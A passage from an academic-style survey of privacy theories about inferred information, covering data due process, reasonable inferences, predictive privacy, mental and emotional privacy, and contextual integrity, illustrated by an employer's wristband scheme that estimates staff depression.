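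US privacy law, on their account, mainly regulates three activities: collecting information, processing it and disclosing it. One statute forbids the unauthorised collection of private communications, another restricts the use of financial records, and a third forbids the disclosure of video rental records. A prediction can fall outside all three types of rule. A single search or an afternoon's drive reveals little when a company records it, and nobody can say beforehand which analysis will reveal something intimate. The last disclosure of the data may also happen before anyone draws the sensitive conclusion. In one of their examples, the FBI gathers crime data from many local police databases and then predicts that your street is likely to house sex offenders, which no local force had disclosed because none knew it.

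Gossip and leaks expose a fact that somebody already held and had a chance to protect, though Ruth herself may have had no say. If Ruth tells a friend that she is depressed and the friend tells the office, the friend could have kept quiet. If someone steals her medical file, the clinic could have guarded it better. But nobody held the vendor's estimate before the vendor produced it, so a duty of confidence could stop the vendor from spreading the estimate but not from producing it.

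This is a difference of kind between inference and disclosure, but it applies to human deduction as well as to software. A colleague who notices that Ruth has stopped coming to lunch and guesses why hasn't heard the reason from anyone either. Ruth also had some choice, since she could have refused to wear the wristband, but she couldn't share her pulse and withhold the conclusion drawn from it. Crawford and Schultz ask when a shop should seek consent from a pregnant teenager who is buying vitamins, given that she can't know which purchase will lead the software to flag her.

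Because they see no good moment to intervene earlier, they would protect people when a company uses a prediction to judge them. They call this "procedural data due process", after the constitutional rule that the US government must give people notice and a hearing before an impartial adjudicator if it wants to take away their liberty or property. An insurer that denied cover because it predicted a disease would have to tell the customer what it had predicted and what kinds of data it had used. The customer could then examine the evidence and correct mistakes. If the company wanted to keep its methods secret, a neutral arbiter could examine them instead, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The company would have to keep a record of how it reached each prediction. The arbiter would judge whether the process was fair, not whether the prediction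 was right. Protection would be strongest in health and policing and weakest in advertising.

This would help Ruth if her manager left her off the promotion list, because she could contest the decision. It does less for people who don't know what they have lost. Crawford and Schultz imagine landlords who stop advertising publicly and show their flats only to people an algorithm picks. Someone who never saw the flat can't ask for a hearing about it, so in such cases Crawford and Schultz would rely mainly on public agencies to audit the companies.

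### Conclusions that are hard to check

Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), are more concerned with people's loss of control over how others see them. Most of us know roughly what other people will infer from our behaviour. Someone who arrives drunk at a job interview knows what impression it makes, but someone whose credit score is affected by how they click through web pages probably doesn't, and so can't do much about it. Wachter and Mittelstadt worry that people in this position will censor themselves. They also think profiles fix people's reputations in place, because a profile can last for years and be passed from one organisation to another.

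They define an inference as information about an identifiable person that someone creates by deduction or reasoning, rather than merely observing it or collecting it from that person. Their proposal covers only "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or if it is hard to verify but is used in important decisions such as lending or hiring. They considered requiring both conditions but thought this would set the threshold too high.

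Under the proposed right, a company would have to justify a high-risk inference before drawing it on a large scale. The vendor would need to explain why pulse and skin conductance are an acceptable basis for judging someone's mood, why an estimate of depression is relevant to a wellness scheme, and whether its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Germany once had similar rules for credit scoring, which required sound methods and lawfully obtained data and forbade predictions based on a person's address alone.

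Ruth could also challenge her own estimate afterwards. How much this would achieve depends on what was inferred. If a company wrongly infers that Jessie owns her home, Jessie can produce her lease, and the company has good reason to correct its records. If it infers that Jade will default on a loan within five years, Jade can only offer more information and hope to persuade it. Wachter and Mittelstadt deliberately leave the final judgement with the company. In a summary for the Oxford Internet Institute, they add that society still needs standards for when it is acceptable to infer someone's mental health from data such as clicking behaviour. Their right would therefore make the vendor justify its estimate, but would not determine whether the estimate is acceptable.

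They also quote an awkward remark by Posner, that if people have a right to misrepresent their character, others "have a legitimate interest in unmasking the deception". An airline might make this argument about a pilot who hides a serious illness. Any right over how others see us has to account for this interest, and a duty to give reasons does so better than a veto would.

Secrecy probably doesn't make inference special. People gossip about others without their knowledge, and the victims of a leak may never hear about it. A manager who privately decides that Ruth can't take pressure doesn't have to tell her, and might struggle to explain the judgment if she asked. Written references and police files followed people around before computers. Software adds speed, reach and obscurity, but these are differences of degree.

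Someone whose diagnosis leaks usually knows whether it is right, because her doctor told her about it first. Ruth, however, may never have thought of herself as depressed, in which case the vendor has a view about her mind that she doesn't have herself. This can happen without software. In Mainz's example, the doctor, Tom, knows something about Smith's kidneys that Smith doesn't, and a stolen medical file might contain a test result that the patient has not yet received. These are unusual cases of deduction and theft, but a program that screens a whole workforce for undiagnosed conditions will routinely produce cases like Ruth's.

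Error is even less distinctive of inference. Gossip is notoriously unreliable, and existing records also mislead people. Angel and Calo, in *Distinguishing Privacy Law*, mention a renter who lost an apartment because an automated background check pulled in criminal records of women with different middle names, races and birth dates. Crawford and Schultz themselves hold that a prediction can harm someone whether or not it is accurate, so error can't be what makes inference a separate harm.

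The vendor can estimate its mistakes in advance, which may be new. If it knows that six in ten of the people it flags are depressed, then it knows that it has probably mislabelled about 40 of every 100 employees it flags, though not which 40. This makes its conduct harder to excuse than that of someone who believes the false rumour they spread, but the 40 suffer much the same injury as the rumour's victims.

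### Patterns built from strangers' data

The vendor could learn little about depression from Ruth's readings if it had no volunteers to compare her with. Solow-Niederman (2022) builds her account on this dependence in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*. In the inference economy, as she calls it, organisations use machine learning, software that finds patterns in large amounts of data, to draw conclusions about people who may not appear in the original data. The law mostly protects information that identifies someone, but these conclusions belong to a category she calls "information that might be about you". She also thinks individuals can't protect themselves by being careful, because they can't anticipate which innocuous details will matter.

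Solow-Niederman proposes regulating the relationships between organisations as well as the flow of data. Much privacy law concerns a company and its customer, and she adds a third party, the firms that process data others have collected. The law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed a draft of her article for Jotwell, a site where academics recommend new legal scholarship, illustrated the point with Clearview AI. The company copied millions of photos from sites including Facebook and LinkedIn, trained a facial-recognition system on them and sold the service to police forces. It had no dealings with the people in the photos, so rules about customer consent did little to protect them. According to Ohm, Solow-Niederman suggests that regulators might look harder at mergers that give a company more computing power, and that the FTC might act against websites that claim to prohibit mass copying but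 fail to detect or stop it.

In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) argues that an organisation violates a person's predictive privacy when it predicts personal information about them, without their knowledge and against their will, from the data of many other people. It can make these predictions once enough people have disclosed a sensitive trait alongside ordinary data about their behaviour. Some of them don't realise what companies can do with the combination, and others think they have nothing to hide. Their disclosures expose everyone who resembles them, however careful those people have been.

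Because no individual can prevent this alone, Mühlhoff wants groups and communities to hold the rights that European law gives to individuals, such as the right to see data or have it deleted. He would also restrict the processing of anonymised data, which European law leaves largely free. If the wristband vendor removed every name from the volunteers' questionnaires, the model it built from them would still work just as well on Ruth.

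Read literally, Mühlhoff's definition is too broad. It covers even Tom, who worked out the state of Smith's kidneys using what doctors had learned from many other patients, and few people would say that Tom and the wristband vendor had done the same thing. Mühlhoff could reasonably reply that his real target is the "prediction power" of large platform companies, which Tom does not have. But then the wrong depends on power and scale, and much less on whose data the prediction uses.

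Gossip also relies on information about strangers, for instance when people say that a man will drink because men like him do. Even a leaked diagnosis depends on other patients, since the doctor who made it used medical knowledge gained from them. Dependence on other people's data is therefore a difference of degree, though a large one. Smith could have looked up dialysis in a library, but Ruth can't read the vendor's model and might not understand it if she could.

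The choice of remedy still depends heavily on this feature. Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, imagines that Alice agrees to share health data from a wearable device. The data helps a model identify a raised cancer risk in her ZIP code, and her neighbour Bob then faces closer insurance screening. Bob has never used the device, so he gets no privacy notice, and he can't easily ask to see or correct data held by a company that doesn't know who he is. Requiring the company to identify everyone its model might affect would create another privacy problem.

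Collective rights would avoid this difficulty, but restrictions aimed at the vendor could easily apply to medical researchers too, since they also look for patterns in anonymised data. Ohm notes that inference can advance science as well as cause harm, and that Solow-Niederman leaves some of the hard questions about telling the two apart to later work.

### Claims about the future

Matsumi and Solove (2025), in *The Prediction Society*, argue that predictions about the future need different treatment from inferences about the past or present. If the wristband software also predicted that Ruth would take long-term sick leave within a year, four problems they describe could follow.

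The first is fossilization, where the software projects old patterns forward. If many people at Ruth's depot went sick under a manager who has since left, the software may mark down staff who never met him. The second is unfalsifiability. Ruth can't show that the prediction is false until the year is over, and a legal right to correct inaccurate data doesn't help her in the meantime. The third arises if the company intervenes. If it lightens her workload and she stays well, nobody can tell whether the software was wrong or the lighter workload helped. The fourth is that the prediction may fulfil itself. The company might take away Ruth's best projects because it expects her to be absent, and she might lose heart and go off sick, which its records would show as a successful prediction.

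According to a Jotwell review of a draft of the article, Matsumi and Solove want legislators to require scientific testing of predictive systems and to give people a way to escape the consequences of predictions that nobody can verify. They also suggest that predictions should expire, so that a forecast a company made about Ruth at 25 couldn't affect her at 50. They don't expect individual complaints to be enough, because they think widespread prediction shifts power over the future from the people concerned to the organisations that make and use the predictions.

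Gossip contains predictions too. If enough friends say that a couple won't last, they may help to separate them, and a teacher who hears that a pupil is trouble may treat him in a way that makes him misbehave. Shrewd observers make similar forecasts. Leaked records are different in kind, because a thief can steal a doctor's forecast of Ruth's sick leave, but no record exists yet of leave she hasn't taken.

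But this difference applies only to some inferences. The estimate that Ruth is depressed is about the present, so a psychiatrist could check it by examining her this week. Since Matsumi and Solove distinguish predictions from other inferences, their argument doesn't show that inference in general does a separate harm.

It is also unclear whether the harm is to Ruth's privacy. Next year's sick leave is not yet a fact that she could keep secret. The forecast may reveal something about her present health, but the original estimate already raised that problem. The forecast adds the risk that she loses a fair chance to do well. The Jotwell reviewer called for legislation that goes beyond privacy and data protection.

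### Discrimination and manipulation as privacy harms

Angel and Calo think that privacy scholars have stretched the word "privacy" too far, and they blame the influence of Solove's list of privacy problems. On their reading, his approach counts something as a privacy problem when the right people, typically courts, public officials and established scholars, talk about it as one. Facebook once withheld advertising for financial services from older and female users, and a family in a mostly Asian American neighbourhood paid more for test preparation. Angel and Calo observe that either case would fit in at a privacy law conference but a fake news screenshot on TikTok would not, and that nobody can explain the difference.

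Angel and Calo point out that others had raised similar doubts. Dwork and Mulligan argued in 2013 that privacy controls do not address worries about how big data sorts people into classes, and Zarsky has argued that theories of manipulation deal with manipulation better than theories of privacy do.

Angel and Calo want a clearer boundary for practical reasons. They think the FTC may be the better agency for violations of information privacy, while the Civil Rights Division of the US Justice Department knows more about discrimination. Using "privacy" for both problems also hides conflicts between protecting personal information and preventing discrimination. To find out whether the wristband software misjudges women more often than men, the vendor has to know which employees are women. A rule against collecting that information would protect the staff's data but make the bias harder to detect.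 If both aims count as privacy, the concept doesn't help anyone choose between them.

The objection is strongest against Crawford and Schultz, who define their harm in terms of bias and discrimination. In Skopek's example, the tenants the landlord excluded would have much the same complaint if he had used no software. Mühlhoff also worries about discrimination and exploitation, but under his definition an unwanted prediction violates predictive privacy even if the company then treats everyone fairly.

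One reply is that privacy scholarship works better without a strict boundary. Hartzog (2021), in *What Is Privacy? That's the Wrong Question*, credits Solove with moving scholars and lawmakers past the question of definition and on to larger problems. Angel and Calo agree that this approach has produced many insights, but they object to its drawbacks. Solove (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, replies to those who doubt that privacy law is the right tool for AI. He accepts that existing privacy law falls far short, but argues that it could do much more if legislators conceived of it properly. Both replies are about what is useful, and neither shows that a biased price is a privacy harm.

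A better reply is that one course of action can involve two wrongs. A landlord who wants to exclude tenants for a trait they keep hidden must first find out who has it. The tenants can object both to the discrimination and to the landlord's finding out, though Mainz would reject the second objection if the landlord inferred the trait from information he held legitimately.

Under the definition of objective harm in Calo's earlier work, a manager who drops Ruth from the promotion list because of the estimate harms her privacy as well as treating her unfairly. The family that paid more for test preparation has a weaker claim under that definition. If the company set its prices by neighbourhood, it acted on a general pattern without drawing any conclusion about that family.

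## The view that mental and bodily states need special protection

Mainz's Inference Principle and Mühlhoff's definition of predictive privacy both treat Jones's vote and Ruth's depression alike. Some writers, most of whom work on the ethics of neurotechnology (devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system), argue that conclusions about a person's mind need more protection than other inferences. They argue that the bodily measurements behind those conclusions may need more protection too.

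### Signals a person cannot hold back

Ruth can decide what to tell her doctor and what to post online, but she can't decide how much she sweats. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste (2025), in *Mental privacy*, argue that data about the nervous system differ from ordinary personal data partly because they reflect involuntary and even subconscious activity. Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a Leiden doctoral thesis about software that recognises emotions, uses the term "affective leakages" for blushing, shaking and other expressions that people don't mean to produce. People can't suppress some of these at all. They can suppress others with effort, but are unlikely to manage many at once. This makes it hard for them to protect their privacy in the usual way, by sharing less.

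Involuntary signals may also reveal something the person doesn't know. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (Chandler, 2025) mentions drowsiness, which a driver may fail to notice. The legal scholar Georgios Bouchagiar, whose paper PYMNTS summarises, worries about police using AI to infer emotions that no human observer could see or that have not yet become conscious. Someone who doesn't know a fact about herself can't decide whom to tell. But Smith didn't know about his kidneys either, so this alone doesn't set the mind apart.

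### Choosing what to express

People can usually keep some of their thoughts and feelings to themselves. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy*, an article in the journal Neuroethics, treats this as a mental capacity. Ordinary observers can't see directly into someone's mind and have to rely on behaviour. Because people can adjust their behaviour, they can choose which beliefs and feelings to show.

In *Mental privacy, self-expression, and hermeneutical injustice*, a conference poster, the philosopher Peter Zuk bases mental privacy on the value of self-expression, by which he means expressing one's own awareness of one's mental life. Central to his account is the idea that neurotechnology is especially threatening because it bypasses a person's behaviour entirely. He also thinks that accounts based on control work badly for children who are too young to govern themselves.

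Ienca (2021) makes a related argument about freedom of thought in *On Neurorights*, citing the historian J. B. Bury, who wrote that nobody can stop a man from thinking what he likes as long as he conceals it. Ienca takes this to suggest that people need to be able to conceal their thoughts in order to think freely. If an employer could detect which staff resented a new policy, some of them might try not to resent it, rather than just keep quiet about it.

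### Authority over one's own feelings

When Ruth says she is fine, her colleagues normally believe her unless they have a reason not to, and data from a device can give them one. Chandler asks whether it is fair to set aside someone's own account of their mental state in favour of brain data. She adds that people who defer to such data may begin to doubt their own perceptions, which could harm them psychologically.

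Zuk uses the word "exospection" for learning about one's own mental states from a device. His example is a trial of attention-monitoring headbands in Chinese classrooms. By early 2019, the trial had involved 10,000 schoolchildren aged 10 to 17. A girl whose headband reports that she is distracted might stop asking herself whether she was bored, tired or thinking about something more interesting. Zuk connects this to "hermeneutical injustice", the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term, which he explains as a reduction in people's resources for interpreting their own lives. He presents this as a risk and calls for more empirical work. The classroom trial does not confirm that the harm occurs.

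This harm can occur even when the estimate is right. A doctor may also tell Ruth that she is depressed when she thinks she isn't, but will normally have asked her how she feels first.

The argument from authority can also support using the device. Chandler describes the use in Indian criminal cases of "brain mapping", which resembles tests that look in brain activity for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime. Jaga Arjan Dangar, who was accused of murder, asked for the test because he thought he had no other way to prove his innocence. Chandler calls the technique relatively unproven, and forensic scientists in India have criticised it vigorously. But she points out that existing ways of judging people are also flawed, and that courts disbelieve some people more readily than others. Someone whom courts readily disbelieve may have less to lose from the test, provided that the choice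 to take it is theirs.

### Narrow and broad mental privacy

In 2017 Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a single right to mental privacy. As Ienca described it in 2021, the right covered all information about a person's mind, whether inferred from brain recordings or from indirect evidence such as behaviour. In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (2026), Ienca divides the idea in two. He borrows the division from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky and colleagues separated a narrow meaning of "language faculty" from a broad one.

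In its narrow sense, mental privacy is at stake when others decode what someone is thinking, feeling, intending, remembering or perceiving now. Researchers have, for instance, used activity in the visual cortex to reconstruct pictures that people were looking at. Ienca stresses that such methods infer thoughts rather than extract them directly. Each method is trained on many paired examples to model how the brain tends to encode a certain kind of content, and then estimates the likeliest content behind a new recording. He thinks decoding can still violate privacy, just as reading a private diary does even though the reader has to interpret it. This is close to Munch's point that a snooper can do wrong with evidence that is only probable.

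Mental privacy in the broad sense concerns statistical links between neural, physiological or behavioural data about a person and features of their mind or brain, such as a personality trait, fatigue or a risk of illness. Ienca's example is a marker of depression risk that researchers derive from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity taken at the scalp. Anyone who has the result knows something intimate about the person, although nobody accessed a thought or feeling during the test.

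He identifies a different wrong for each sense. In the narrow sense, the access itself is objectionable, largely regardless of what anyone does with it afterwards. He quotes the philosopher Michael Lynch, who imagined someone reading all your thoughts and feelings telepathically and wrote that "your existence as a distinct person would begin to shrink". In the broad sense, the harm lies in building a profile that others can use to sort people, set prices for them, exclude them or discriminate against them.

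Ienca also proposes different safeguards for decoding. He calls for informed consent tied to a specific purpose, and he gives weight to whether the person means to communicate. Here he builds on Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong, who compare two ways of restoring speech to people who have lost it. One reads signals in the motor cortex that are closely tied to a deliberate attempt to speak. The other needs stricter safeguards because it reads signals about meaning, which are active whether or not the person wants to say anything.

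Intention is little help in judging statistical conclusions, because the person may not be trying to convey anything. A speech implant could also reveal cognitive decline without decoding a sentence, and a patient's wish to speak doesn't settle whether anyone may use the implant for that. Ienca wants such conclusions to face the kind of review found in data protection law. An organisation would have to use the data only for the purpose for which it was generated, and show that the inference is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. An independent body would check that nobody repurposed the data.

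| | Narrow sense | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|
| What others learn | The content of a present mental state | A trait, condition or risk |
| Example | The words someone is silently trying to say | A marker of depression risk |
| Main wrong | Access to the state, whatever follows | A profile that others can use against the person |
| Safeguard | Informed consent for a stated purpose | Limits on purpose, tests of necessity and proportionality, independent oversight |

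The wristband belongs in the broad column because its software infers Ruth's condition statistically from her pulse and skin conductance, without decoding her thoughts. On Ienca's view, the purpose and necessity of this inference therefore matter more than her signature on the consent form. If the staff supplied their readings for a fitness scheme, an estimate of depression falls outside its purpose. If the company set the scheme up to support mental health, it would still have to explain why a confidential counselling line would not be enough.

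A version that flashed "stressed" during a meeting would be harder to classify. Stress is a feeling Ruth has now, which suggests the narrow sense. But Ienca defines that sense in terms of decoding from brain data, and he lists present levels of fatigue and attention under the broad one. Ruth's complaint would still be that her colleagues could see how she felt, which is much closer to the wrong he associates with decoding.

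His division also weakens the case for treating the depression estimate as special. He writes that broad inference from brain data raises the same worry as genetic and behavioural data, though brain data make it worse because they are unusually rich, are involuntary, and accumulate over long periods. On his account, decoding most clearly sets the mind apart, and an employer cannot decode the mind from pulse data.

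### Neural data and cognitive biometrics

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste make the stronger claim that neural data are uniquely sensitive because they reveal memories, emotions, personality and health, and can forecast behaviour. They also draw on human rights law, which treats freedom of thought as an absolute right that no state may restrict. If thought is inviolable, they argue, so are the data from which others can infer it.

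The conclusion is too strong as it stands. People can also infer what someone thinks from diaries, conversations and tweets, and nobody proposes that all of these should be inviolable. The argument needs a reason to limit this protection to the nervous system, and the best candidate is that its signals are involuntary.

Their definition of neural data includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, as well as indirect measurements. A brain scan that tracks blood flow counts because blood flow indicates neural activity, and muscle signals count because muscle fibres respond to nerve cells in the spinal cord. Nerves also control the sweat glands, so Ruth's skin conductance could plausibly qualify. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste say that some signals from outside the brain should count, but they don't draw a boundary.

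They suggest several remedies, including regulating all neurotechnology as medical devices and giving users continuing control over their data. They cite a review of thirty consumer neurotechnology companies by the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group. Twenty-nine kept unrestricted rights of access to their customers' neural data, and none adequately explained how sensitive the data were. This shows poor practice, although a review of sleep-tracker companies might have found much the same.

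*Neural Data and Mental Privacy* accepts that neural data have unique features and create new risks. But it rejects a proposal by campaigners for "neurorights" that the law should treat neural data like organic tissue, arguing that the features the campaigners cite don't support the analogy.

Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, think a category limited to neural data is too narrow. Researchers have used eye tracking and heart rate, as well as EEG, to predict traits such as drug use and sexual orientation. Magee and colleagues propose the category of cognitive biometric data, which covers neural data and any other biometric sensor readings that someone could process to infer mental states, whether cognitive (thinking and understanding), affective (feeling) or conative (wanting and intending). They compare raw readings to ink on paper, which carries meaning only in certain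 arrangements. Under their definition, a company that estimated depression with a headset would have the same duties as one that used a wristband.

They also examined the privacy policies of seventeen makers of fitness wearables, brain-computer interfaces and virtual or augmented reality headsets. Every maker of wearables or brain-computer interfaces said that it collected cognitive biometric data in at least some circumstances. All but one of the seventeen policies also allowed the company to collect contextual data, such as location or app use. Context makes the readings much more revealing. For example, a company can learn much more from knowing that Ruth's pulse rises whenever she enters her manager's office than from knowing only that it is raised.

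For places without adequate laws, Magee and colleagues propose a "privacy floor" of four protections: informed consent, limits on how much data a company collects and why, rights to see and correct data, and security. They note that the right to correct data matters more for faulty conclusions than for raw readings. They also recommend that devices process raw readings locally where possible. Ruth's wristband could then send the vendor her step count without the pulse readings the vendor needs to estimate her mood. This seems more useful to Ruth than the consent requirement because, as Chandler points out, an employer can make a job conditional on consent.

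### Emotional privacy

Prégent is less concerned with what others learn about a person than with whether that person can still control her own expressions. People show some feelings and hide others, for instance by looking away or smiling when they aren't happy. Prégent doesn't regard this as dishonest, because social life depends on it.

The theory separates two levels of emotional privacy. Someone has actual emotional privacy when she controls what others can tell about a particular feeling, and loses it whenever she blushes. She has standing emotional privacy when she is able to exercise such control, even if that control sometimes fails. Prégent illustrates the difference with Daniel, who whispers a delicate remark to a friend in a café, only for the friend to repeat it loudly enough that a stranger hears. Daniel has lost control of the remark, but he can still lower his voice or move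 to another table. On another visit, someone drugs his drink, and he loses the ability to control what he reveals and starts announcing his secrets to the room.

Prégent proposes a moral right that protects this ability. Someone violates a person's right to emotional privacy if and only if that person's "expressive ability" over information about her feelings is defeated. This happens when she can no longer use her expressions in any meaningful way to manage how readable her feelings are, so her expressions no longer serve their social function. The right is pro tanto, meaning it always counts but other considerations can outweigh it.

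In one scenario, Marie, a senior surgeon in the middle of a custody dispute, arrives at work looking composed. A screen linked to the hospital's emotion monitors displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her colleagues, and the system suspends her authority to sign pre-operative orders. Her colleagues read her calm as a pretence, and she can't keep her divorce out of the operating unit. In another, viewers point their phones at a minister who is apologising for a teenager's death. An app scores her remorse at 10%, and her apology fails to calm public anger.

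Some people would say the public is better off knowing. Prégent replies that an apology on behalf of an institution doesn't always depend on private remorse. Doctors and police officers often have to give bad news to families, and detachment may protect them without making their words worthless to those who hear them.

Because these practices benefit everyone, Prégent thinks individual consent can't by itself justify defeating a person's expressive ability. Consent might be enough for a brief airport check, where travellers and staff don't rely on one another's expressions as friends or colleagues do. A hospital could still protect its patients by checking surgeons confidentially, unless it showed that only visible monitoring would keep patients safe.

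Only some versions of the wristband case meet Prégent's condition. If the vendor calculates one estimate and nobody consults it, Ruth's expressions work as they did before. If her manager can look up a fresh mood score before each meeting, they mostly stop working. Prégent also holds that the harm begins once reliable recognition is continuously available, even if nobody reads the output. That is harder to accept when the person and everyone around her behave as before.

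Prégent assumes in these scenarios that the technology recognizes emotions perfectly, to isolate the harm that would remain without mistakes. A less accurate device could do similar damage if Marie's colleagues believed what it displayed.

### People have always read faces

Friends and colleagues routinely infer each other's moods without asking, and social life would be impossible if they didn't. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has used comparisons with everyday observation to challenge several privacy complaints. He argued that any moral difference between a security camera and a person watching the street from a window must lie in how the two operate, and he could find no such difference. He later made a similar argument about neurotechnology.

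According to Prégent, Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold replied to Ryberg that a state that runs cameras, unlike a neighbour, has coercive power and can keep records. Ryberg was not persuaded, because these differences don't show that the cameras violate anyone's privacy. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* replies that a practice can be common and still wrong, as murder is. This reply is weak, because people could live together without murder but not without reading one another's moods.

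The article's better reply is that people can limit what others infer by changing how they behave. Ruth can put on a brave face for her colleagues, but that doesn't affect a sensor on her wrist. Prégent adds that human observers interpret expressions in conversation and can revise their interpretations, whereas a machine classifies people without any exchange. Prégent also compares the change to how small improvements turned mobile phones into smartphones, a different kind of device.

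Prégent defines "fully functional" emotion recognition as a practice that has already become different from human recognition. The phone comparison therefore explains what would be wrong with such a system, but doesn't show that any existing product is one.

Chandler argues that the law protects private spaces partly because they shelter people from the inferences observers would draw. Societies therefore already limit ordinary mind-reading, mostly with walls and doors, so the argument doesn't depend on assumptions about future machines. Ruth's colleagues can't see her after she leaves the office, but if she wears the wristband all day, it goes home with her.

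Some sceptics argue the opposite, that nobody can invade mental privacy because only Ruth can know what her sadness is like. Only she can know this, but it is irrelevant to most people's worries. Ruth minds her manager knowing that she is sad, and he can know that without feeling her sadness.

### Equally intimate conclusions from other data

Samaritans Radar looked for signs of suicidal feelings in public tweets, without using a sensor. *Neural Data and Mental Privacy* itself cites research that used Facebook Likes to predict sexual orientation, political views, happiness and drug use. If Likes can support such intimate conclusions, it is hard to see why pulse data should get more protection.

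Part of an answer is that these states are involuntary, whereas Ruth chooses what to like. But this protects her only once she learns what her Likes reveal. She can then stop using Facebook's button or press it at random, while a pulse would be much harder to fake. The article also argues that neural data would make profiling more powerful, because they include processes that may not show in behaviour.

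The cognitive biometrics proposal answers the objection only in part, because it still requires a sensor. Radar would fall outside it, and Magee and colleagues list social media interactions among the sources from which companies can infer mental states. They chose the limit deliberately, because they think their category gives lawmakers a clearer standard than the rival category "mental data", which covers any data that can be used to infer a mental state. Pintarelli and Oxley (2025), in an article also called *Beyond neural data*, argue for protecting people against inferences about their minds and health across technologies. Oxley is the chief executive of Synchron, a neurotechnology firm that may have its own reasons to prefer a rule that doesn't single out its products.

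Each extension makes the boundary harder to find. Magee and colleagues acknowledge that their category is broad, but reply that laws on biometric identification face similar ambiguities and that regulators can publish guidance on doubtful cases. But identification is a fairly definite test, because data either help to pick someone out or they don't. Almost any measurement of the body might reveal something about mood, and researchers keep finding new connections. For example, if people move less when they are depressed, even a cheap step counter collects cognitive biometric data.

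Lawmakers could instead protect the conclusions drawn from data. Ruth's pulse would then count as ordinary data until someone used it to estimate her mood, and an estimate based on her tweets would get the same protection as one based on her pulse. But the vendor could store years of readings under ordinary rules and analyse them later. Researchers don't even agree on what to protect. Prégent reports that Susser and Cabrera found them divided between brain data, the contents of the mind and the integrity of mental life more broadly.

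A rule about conclusions would also need an exception for the friend who notices that Ruth seems low. Lawmakers could limit the rule to organisations that estimate moods systematically, but the protection would then depend on scale and power, as Mühlhoff's does, and only partly on anything special about the mind.

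## The view that existing privacy theory already covers inference

Some scholars think the theory of contextual integrity, which dates from 2004, can already explain what is wrong with the vendor's estimate. They therefore see no need for the new concept Mühlhoff proposes to deal with predictions, or for the new protection for the mind that many writers on neurotechnology propose. Even *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, describes it as a dominant theory, and perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

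### The five parameters of an information flow

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. "Flow" is her neutral word for information passing from one party to another. On this definition, a patient who describes her symptoms to her doctor gives up no privacy at all, whereas Hernández would say that she has lost some to the doctor. Every flow has five parameters:

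- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as with consent, in confidence, under a warrant or for sale.

Norms about these flows belong to social settings such as healthcare, education and friendship, each with its own roles and purposes. Some norms are laws, and others are customs that nobody needs to state. If you tell a good friend about your troubled marriage, you both know that she shouldn't pass it on.

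Changing any one parameter creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies this to AI companies that refer users' conversations to the police. The user sent the words to the company to get a reply. When the company sends the same words to the police, the sender, the recipient and the terms all change.

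To identify a breach, an analyst compares the new flow with the existing norm on all five parameters. Any departure from the norm is a prima facie violation, meaning that it counts as a violation unless a further argument justifies it. That argument must consider the interests of everyone affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, so Nissenbaum defends medical confidentiality partly because healthcare works badly without it. The same purposes can also justify limiting a patient's confidentiality, for example when a doctor reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

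### The wristband, step by step

Ruth is the subject of every flow in the wristband scheme except the second, where the volunteers are the subjects.

| Step | Sender and recipient | Type of information | Transmission principle | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Ruth to the vendor | Pulse and skin conductance | Consent, for a fitness scheme | Probably acceptable, if staff are free to refuse |
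| Pattern | Volunteers to the vendor | Readings and questionnaire answers | Consent, for research | Acceptable, if the vendor keeps its promises to them |
| Conclusion | No obvious sender; the vendor ends up with the estimate | Ruth's mental health | Ruth has not agreed to any | Disputed |
| Action | Vendor to employer | Ruth's mental health | Without her knowledge | Prima facie violation |

An employer normally learns that someone is depressed from the employee herself, or from her doctor with her agreement. The vendor's list departs from this norm in both its sender and its terms. If a receptionist at Ruth's clinic emailed her diagnosis to her manager, that would also be a breach, because the information would reach her employer without her agreement. Unlike the receptionist, the vendor passes on an inference rather than a record, but none of the five parameters covers how the sender came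 to know. An analyst can therefore condemn both flows without asking whether anyone had disclosed the fact before.

The employer might still argue that the list is meant to help struggling staff. But if the staff discover what the wristbands reveal, some will take them off, and the wellness scheme will fail to help them. Sending the estimate only to a confidential counsellor Ruth has chosen would be easier to defend, because it changes who receives the estimate and on what terms.

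### Norms for inferred information

Nissenbaum compares inference to a food chain in which people derive "higher-order" data, such as a heart condition, from "lower-order" data, such as weight and step counts. Companies tend to assume that the rules for lower-order data also apply to whatever they derive from it. An insurer that buys a fitness-tracking firm might therefore handle predictions of heart disease under the same loose terms as step counts. She thinks this confuses what is technically possible with what is morally defensible. If the norm is that Facebook may learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook breaches the norm by inferring it from other data.

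This contradicts Mainz, who holds that any inference from legitimately obtained information is legitimate. Nissenbaum uses the analogy of a fertilizer bomb. Farmers can buy the fertilizer, but harmless ingredients don't make a bomb acceptable. A dangerous product can also justify restrictions on its ingredients. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed requiring anyone who buys more than a set amount of ammonium nitrate fertilizer to register. By the same reasoning, what pulse readings reveal about depression could justify stricter rules for the readings.

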